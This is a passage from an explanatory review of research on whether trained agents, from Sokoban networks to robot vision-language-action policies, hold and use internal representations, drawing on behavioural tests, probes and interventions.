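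Rewording the instructions did relatively little harm, but this does not show that the models understood them. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, so the scene alone must have been enough for it to work out what to do. They then kept the scene and asked for a different object in it, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

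The last test is the most informative. A robot given a blank or meaningless instruction has no correct response, so doing the one thing it has learned to do in that scene is not obviously wrong. A robot that fetches soup when asked for sauce, however, has either ignored the instruction or failed to connect it with the right object.

Robot policies have improved since then, but unevenly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8 per cent overall on LIBERO-Plus and 96.2 per cent with new starting poses, though new viewpoints and large rearrangements remain a problem. A policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded in 96.75 per cent of attempts on ordinary LIBERO and, without further training, in 80.03 per cent of 10,030 altered versions. *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) reports 98.1 per cent on ordinary tasks and 73.0 per cent on altered ones for another policy, which scored lowest with new camera angles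 and starting poses. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures each policy against its own performance in unaltered conditions.

The policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026), which had no training on LIBERO-PRO, succeeded there in 93.00 per cent of attempts with reworded instructions but only 18.05 per cent with moved objects and 21.45 per cent with changed tasks. A policy that made little use of its instructions would show this pattern, as would one that understood them but could not carry out the new movements. In *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that better perception or control can raise the success rate of embodied agents in general, so researchers can credit language with an improvement only if they compare systems in a way that isolates its contribution.

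### Lacking a concept or failing to use it

People also fail altered tests of concepts they have. Someone who reaches for a light switch in its old place after an electrician has moved it still knows what a light switch is, and most people are much worse at recognising upside-down faces than upright ones. A robot that grasps at the air where a bottle used to be may be making a similar mistake. Its failure could mean that it has no concept of the bottle, that its concept works only in familiar positions, or that it has the concept but does not use it to guide its arm.

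The pattern of errors can help distinguish these explanations. If an agent relies on a cue, its errors should follow the cue wherever the experimenter moves it, as the CoinRun agents' errors did at the permeable wall. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores agents on the suspected substitute goal as well as the intended one. A high score on the substitute shows that the agent has not simply become incompetent, but the agent may still be able to recognise coins and have learned no reason to pursue them.

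A second task can test for this. Researchers could retrain the CoinRun agent to signal whenever a coin is in view, and compare how quickly it learns with an untrained network of the same design. If the CoinRun agent learned much faster than the untrained network, and equally experienced agents from a game without coins did not, it probably already had some internal state that distinguished coins. The comparison with an untrained network is important because training doesn't always help on such tests. In Vafa and colleagues' Othello tests, the transformer that had learned the game was no better than an untrained one at treating different routes to the same board alike, and it was worse at telling different boards apart. Slow learning would be weaker evidence that the agent lacked such a state, since a network may contain the information in a form that is hard to connect to a new output.

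How well a correction generalizes can also help show whether an agent has a concept. A person who learns about the ring trick in Go can defend against rings of many shapes. If KataGo had a general concept of a ring but had failed to apply it, training on some rings should have protected it against others much better than it did. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, so some of its errors come from searching too little, but it still made such errors with ten million search steps per move.

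The experimenter could move the bottle and ask the robot for a response other than grasping, such as turning a camera towards the bottle. If the robot turns the camera to the bottle's new position but sends its gripper to the old one, it has the information but is not using it to grasp.

Researchers could test the taxi network more directly by setting its internal record of its location to the correct intersection after a detour has caused it to make errors. Its next turns should be correct if it has a good map and had only lost track of its location, but the errors should continue if the map is wrong around that intersection.

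## What does looking inside a trained agent add, and where does it mislead?

When a robot fetches soup after being asked for sauce, its network may hold no usable information about the word "sauce", or it may hold that information but never use it to control the arm. The robot's movements look the same in both cases. Researchers have a better chance of telling the two apart in a trained network than in a pigeon, because they can record and change almost anything inside the network.

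### From a probe to an intervention

To train a probe, researchers run the agent many times and record its internal activity at each step, together with the property they are interested in, such as whether the agent has just hit a wall. They fit a simple model that predicts the property from the activity, and test it on new runs. Most probes are linear. If *g* is the list of recorded activities, the probe gives each possible answer *k* a score,

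*l*<sub>k</sub> = *w*<sub>k</sub> · *g*

by multiplying each activity by a fitted weight and adding up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest score.

High accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has. As long as the activity preserves the network's input, a flexible probe with enough examples can work out almost any property for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They studied probes that identify a word's part of speech from the activity of a language network. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary has a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

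selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second could have memorised nearly all its answers.

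*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control tasks rely on the assumption that the network's activity contains no information about the random labels. The paper's probe scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which made it look unselective, although other tests suggested it was selective. Researchers who study agents more often compare a probe of the trained network with a probe of an untrained network or of the raw input.

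A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats high selectivity as a sign that a network really encodes the property. But a network can encode something and never use it, like the firing rate in the Lego robot with living neurons. To test for use, researchers have to intervene. With a linear probe, they can add the weights for answer *k* to the activity:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*<sub>k</sub>

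This raises the score for *k* by ‖*w*<sub>k</sub>‖², the sum of the squared weights, so the probe's output must move towards *k*. The agent's behaviour will change to match only if the agent uses that part of its activity in the way implied by the probe. Comparing the result with that of a random change of the same size shows how much of the effect any disturbance that large would have produced.

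### Navigation without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross simulated copies of real houses without vision, touch or hearing. Each agent sensed only its position and heading relative to its starting point, and received the coordinates of its goal. It could step forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees or stop. Its network had a general-purpose memory but no component designed to hold a map, and training rewarded the agent only for getting closer to the goal and reaching it.

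In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time. Their efficiency averaged 62.9 per cent, measured as the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, with failures counted as zero. An algorithm that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46 per cent, even when the researchers gave it the better direction around each wall.

The agents almost never reached their goal when their memory covered only the latest observation, and their performance improved as it was extended to about a thousand steps. A linear probe could decode from the memory whether the last action had caused a collision, with 98 per cent accuracy, although the agents had no collision sensor. They could infer a collision when a forward step moved them less than usual.

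Wijmans and colleagues then trained a larger probe to draw a floor plan of the area around an agent's path from the agent's memory. The drawn and true plans overlapped by 32.5 per cent on average, against 12.5 per cent when the memory came from an untrained network taken along the same path. When an agent had followed one wall, the probe often drew a second wall parallel to it. Some of this detail must come from the probe, which had learned that houses have corridors. The researchers accept that the memory alone would not be enough to predict unvisited places.

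In one experiment, they copied an agent's memory at the end of a journey into a second blind agent, which then had to make the same journey. The second agent cut out detours and crossed spaces that the first had never entered, with an efficiency of 85.0 per cent. It did equally well in the opposite direction. Second agents given an empty memory, or one from an untrained network, were about 13 percentage points less efficient.

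Those 13 points are a better measure of what the memory contributed than the 22-point gain over the first agent. Even with an empty memory, the second agent did better than the first, partly because the tests left out the 5 per cent of journeys on which the first agent had failed.

The second agent had also trained with such memories, so it had learned how to use them, much as a probe does. The transplant therefore shows that the memory contains enough spatial information for shortcuts and that a navigating agent can use it. It does not show that the first agent used that information as a map. The first agent clearly depended on its memory, but perhaps to track something simpler, such as which walls it had already followed.

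The results for agents with a depth camera were mixed. Floor plans drawn from their memory overlapped with the true plan slightly less than those from an untrained network (40.1 against 42.9 per cent), but scored better on another measure of accuracy (61.8 against 53.1). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents learn to build maps only when the task has no easier solution, and an agent with a camera has less need to remember a wall because it can look again.

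### Plans in a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of how boxes move. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 memory values for every square of the maze, and the network updates these values three times before every move.

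The researchers probed each square for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. Probes given only the 32 values for that square did far better than probes given the board itself. Plotted as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows matched its later moves more closely, as one would expect if the network was improving a plan.

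For the intervention, they built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" along the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, this happened in 90.1 to 98.8 per cent of the first kind of level and 56.2 to 80.6 per cent of the second. With random weights of similar size, it happened in 27.8 to 33.7 per cent of the first kind and 4.1 to 31.5 per cent of the second. Random changes often diverted the agent too, but the probe's weights were much more reliable at making it take the route the researchers had chosen.

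Bush and colleagues designed these levels for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on standard difficult levels, and found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether its property could steer the agent:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of the probe (F1 score, out of 100) | Interventions that changed the action as intended (per cent) |
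|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 |
| The next box | 74.2 | 5.5 |
| The next target | 54.3 | 4.6 |

The figure for boxes rose to 82.5 per cent when the team counted a success if any of the other directions worked without obviously trapping the box. The network seemed to resist pushes that would ruin the level. This would make some interventions fail, but it is what a network that takes account of consequences should do.

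A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that the probes had been partly misleading. A channel is one memory value repeated across every square of the board. The team inspected all 96 channels without a probe and found 59 that directly showed the future paths of boxes or the agent. Changing the channels for the agent's movements altered its action as intended in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent when using the earlier probe, on the same lenient count. The probe had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

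The team then erased what the 59 path channels had stored from one step to the next, and the network solved 57.6 per cent fewer levels. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the number solved by only 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which led to a reduction of 41.3 per cent.

The connections between channels showed how the network makes its plans. Some connections extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and removes it. If two routes are equally good, both appear at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. When the team cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. In 2024 the team had looked for a separate value attached to each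 plan, found none, and tentatively concluded that the network did not compare plans. It does compare them, but through the paths themselves.

This is much stronger evidence of an internal representation than a successful probe, because the researchers could locate the plan, change it and explain how the network produces it. They also found the same kinds of channels and connections in four other trained networks. The analysis was easier because the network is small and its memory is laid out like the board.

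### Robot policies that encode an instruction and ignore it

The robots that carried out their usual task when asked for a different object may not have encoded the new instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four robot policies, including two trained to predict future video as well as actions. In simulation, the policies went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials, and for the requested one in 0.5 to 13.0 per cent. Two of the policies behaved much the same on real robots. Yet linear probes accurately identified the requested object from the policies' internal activity.

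A network receives the instruction as input, so we should expect to find some trace of it inside. In a more informative test, Jiang and colleagues also gave the policies the same camera image with different instructions and compared the actions taking shape in their intermediate layers. Naming another visible object changed these actions, though less than a random sentence did. Random sentences also made the robots worse at their original task. The words therefore affected the robots' movements but rarely determined which object they picked up.

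Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar gap. Probes identified the type of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy in all five policies they tested, but how much the instruction affected behaviour depended on the scene. Without an instruction, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 31.6 per cent of attempts on tasks where the scene largely revealed the goal, and in 5.8 per cent where it did not. With the correct instruction, it succeeded in over 90 per cent on both. When told not to do a task, it did so in 29 of 30 attempts.

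Grant and colleagues also intervened while the robots were moving. They recorded π0.5's activity during one task and wrote it into the same part of the network at every step of another task, in a different scene. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, the robot followed the movements of the first task. Random activity of the same size had no such effect. On a real arm, they moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres before replaying the activity, and in all 50 trials the arm went to the object's old position. They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, not a concept of the task that it could apply to a new scene.

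This conclusion goes further than the intervention supports. The team replaced activity in the last two of the 18 layers that generate movements, where little remains to be computed before the action. Even a policy that located the cup afresh each time would have worked out where to move by those layers, so replaying their activity would send the arm to the old place. Without the replay, the real arm went to the object's new position, so on that task the policy could use what it saw. A more revealing intervention changed the part of the network that processes images and language. In four of the five policies, it restored the choice of goal when there was no instruction, while random changes and changes taken from the wrong task did not.

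The effects of switching off parts of a network are also hard to interpret. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Silencing features chosen for their link to events in one task reduced success on other tasks almost as much as on that one, so many of these features are probably used for handling objects in general. Grant and colleagues, by contrast, found that silencing a single feature often changed nothing. This could happen even if the policy uses the feature, because other features may carry the same information.

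*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports that fixing the activity of certain neurons changed how fast a robot moved or how high it lifted things. These neurons affect movement predictably, but that alone does not show that they represent anything in the scene.

### States that match the world because the agent acted

Unlike a network that labels photographs, an agent that moves affects what it sees next, so a neuron that tracks its actions can appear to represent its surroundings. Suppose an agent comes to a fork where the left corridor has red walls and the right one has blue walls. One of its neurons becomes active when it turns left and stays active for a while. A probe trained on ordinary runs will find that this neuron predicts red walls perfectly, even if the agent cannot see colour. Fitzpatrick's neurons and the measure *R* raised the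 same problem, since sorting an object changes the agent's state.

There are three ways to separate a neuron that responds to red walls from one that drives left turns:

| Test | The neuron responds to red walls | The neuron drives left turns |
|---|---|---|
| Replay a recording of red walls after the agent turns right | Active | Inactive |
| Hold the neuron active before the fork | No effect on the turn | The agent turns left |
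| Carry the agent into the red corridor, whatever it tries to do | Active | Active only if the agent was trying to turn left |

The neuron could also represent the red corridor as a goal. Holding it active would then make the agent turn left, as in the last column, but turn right if someone swapped the colours of the walls.

*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence for a world model inside a robot policy. Probes trained on the policy's internal activity predicted how its encoding of the scene would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps, and did so better than probes given only the current encoding. But the internal activity also contains the action the policy is about to take, and that action causes much of the change. A policy with no knowledge of consequences could therefore pass this test, because the probe could learn what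 each action usually does. A fairer comparison would also give the chosen action to the probes that had only the current encoding.

The labels in the Sokoban experiments also depend on the agent's behaviour, since a box goes left because the agent pushes it left. This doesn't weaken the evidence that the network represents a plan, because a plan is supposed to match the future through the agent carrying it out. The better evidence that the network also represents how the world works is in its connections, which move a path one square in the direction of a push and stop it at walls.

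Each of the three tests changes the system it is meant to explain. During a replay, the agent's movements no longer affect its input. Beer's agent would move from side to side without changing what it sensed, and its neurons could enter states that never occur in a normal trial. A blind navigator that stepped forward during a replay of a turn might register a collision that never happened.

Holding part of a network's state fixed can make it contradict the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues found that strong changes made their Sokoban network act at random, while weak ones had no effect. They usually changed the plan at only one square, so the rest of the network still held the old plan. When they stopped intervening, the agent often went back to a better route.

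In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) used activation patching to locate where language influences a robot's next movement. For 10,000 recorded moments from robot demonstrations, they altered the instruction, restored the original activity in one layer at a time, and measured how far the predicted movement returned towards the demonstrated one. Because the recordings don't include the consequences of the predicted movement, this method cannot show whether a robot would correct a small error a moment later or make it worse.

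Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, describe the same limitation in models of animals. A model fitted to recordings can fail once it controls a body, because its actions take it into situations the recordings do not cover. They recommend training these models both on recordings and in closed loop, where the model controls a simulated body and its actions affect what it senses next.

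Researchers can sometimes check how much a test has distorted the result. When Wijmans and colleagues limited the memory of their trained agents, they put the agents in a situation that training had not prepared them for. They therefore trained new agents with limited memory from the start. These did better than the original agents under the same limit, so the first test had exaggerated the need for a long memory. But even new agents with a memory of 256 steps, the longest the researchers could train, did worse than agents with unlimited memory.

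### Strong signals and modellers' choices

Internal analysis can also mislead because networks trained to compute several features of their input tend to represent simple features more strongly than complex ones, even when they compute both equally well. Common methods of analysis then give the simple features too much weight (Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, *Representation Biases*, 2025).

For example, suppose a network's activity is 3*a* along one direction and 0.5*b* along another, where *a* is a simple feature, *b* is a complex one, and each is equally often +1 or −1. The variances are 9 and 0.25, so *a* accounts for 97 per cent of the total. Someone who keeps only enough directions to explain 95 per cent of the variance will discard *b*. Yet if the next layer multiplies the first direction by 1/3 and the second by 2, both features affect the output equally.

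Wulff and Cangelosi similarly found that, for one of their two robot policies, swapping words such as "left" and "right" had some of the largest estimated effects on the robot's movements but changed the overall pattern of the policy's activity comparatively little.

Lampinen and colleagues also use the example of homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A system that worked this way could use information that no ordinary analysis would find. Bohm's evolved networks scrambled a stored bit across two nodes without any reason to encrypt it, so the lack of such a reason in training doesn't rule out hidden information. A probe or an intervention aimed at *b* can find it however weak it is, but only if the experimenter has thought of *b*. Even in the Sokoban network, 21 of the 96 channels remained too difficult to interpret.

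A model's designers can also produce, through their own choices, the structure they later find in it. Grid cells are neurons in rats and other mammals that fire when the animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced locations, which form a hexagonal pattern. Several teams trained networks to track their position and found units with similar activity, which suggested that grid cells are a natural solution to the task.

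In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Rani Fiete trained many such networks with different designs and settings. Many learned to track position without developing grid-like activity. Whether that activity appeared depended on details such as the form of the output the networks were trained to produce. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that these design choices explained the results better than the task did.

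Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had built some of the earlier models, replied that their theory had already predicted which choices would produce grid cells and which would not, and that the new results agreed with it. This is a good answer to the charge that the pattern was a fluke. But it also means that learning to track position is not enough to produce grid cells, so an observer cannot infer them from successful navigation. Wijmans and colleagues leave open whether their blind agents have grid cells.
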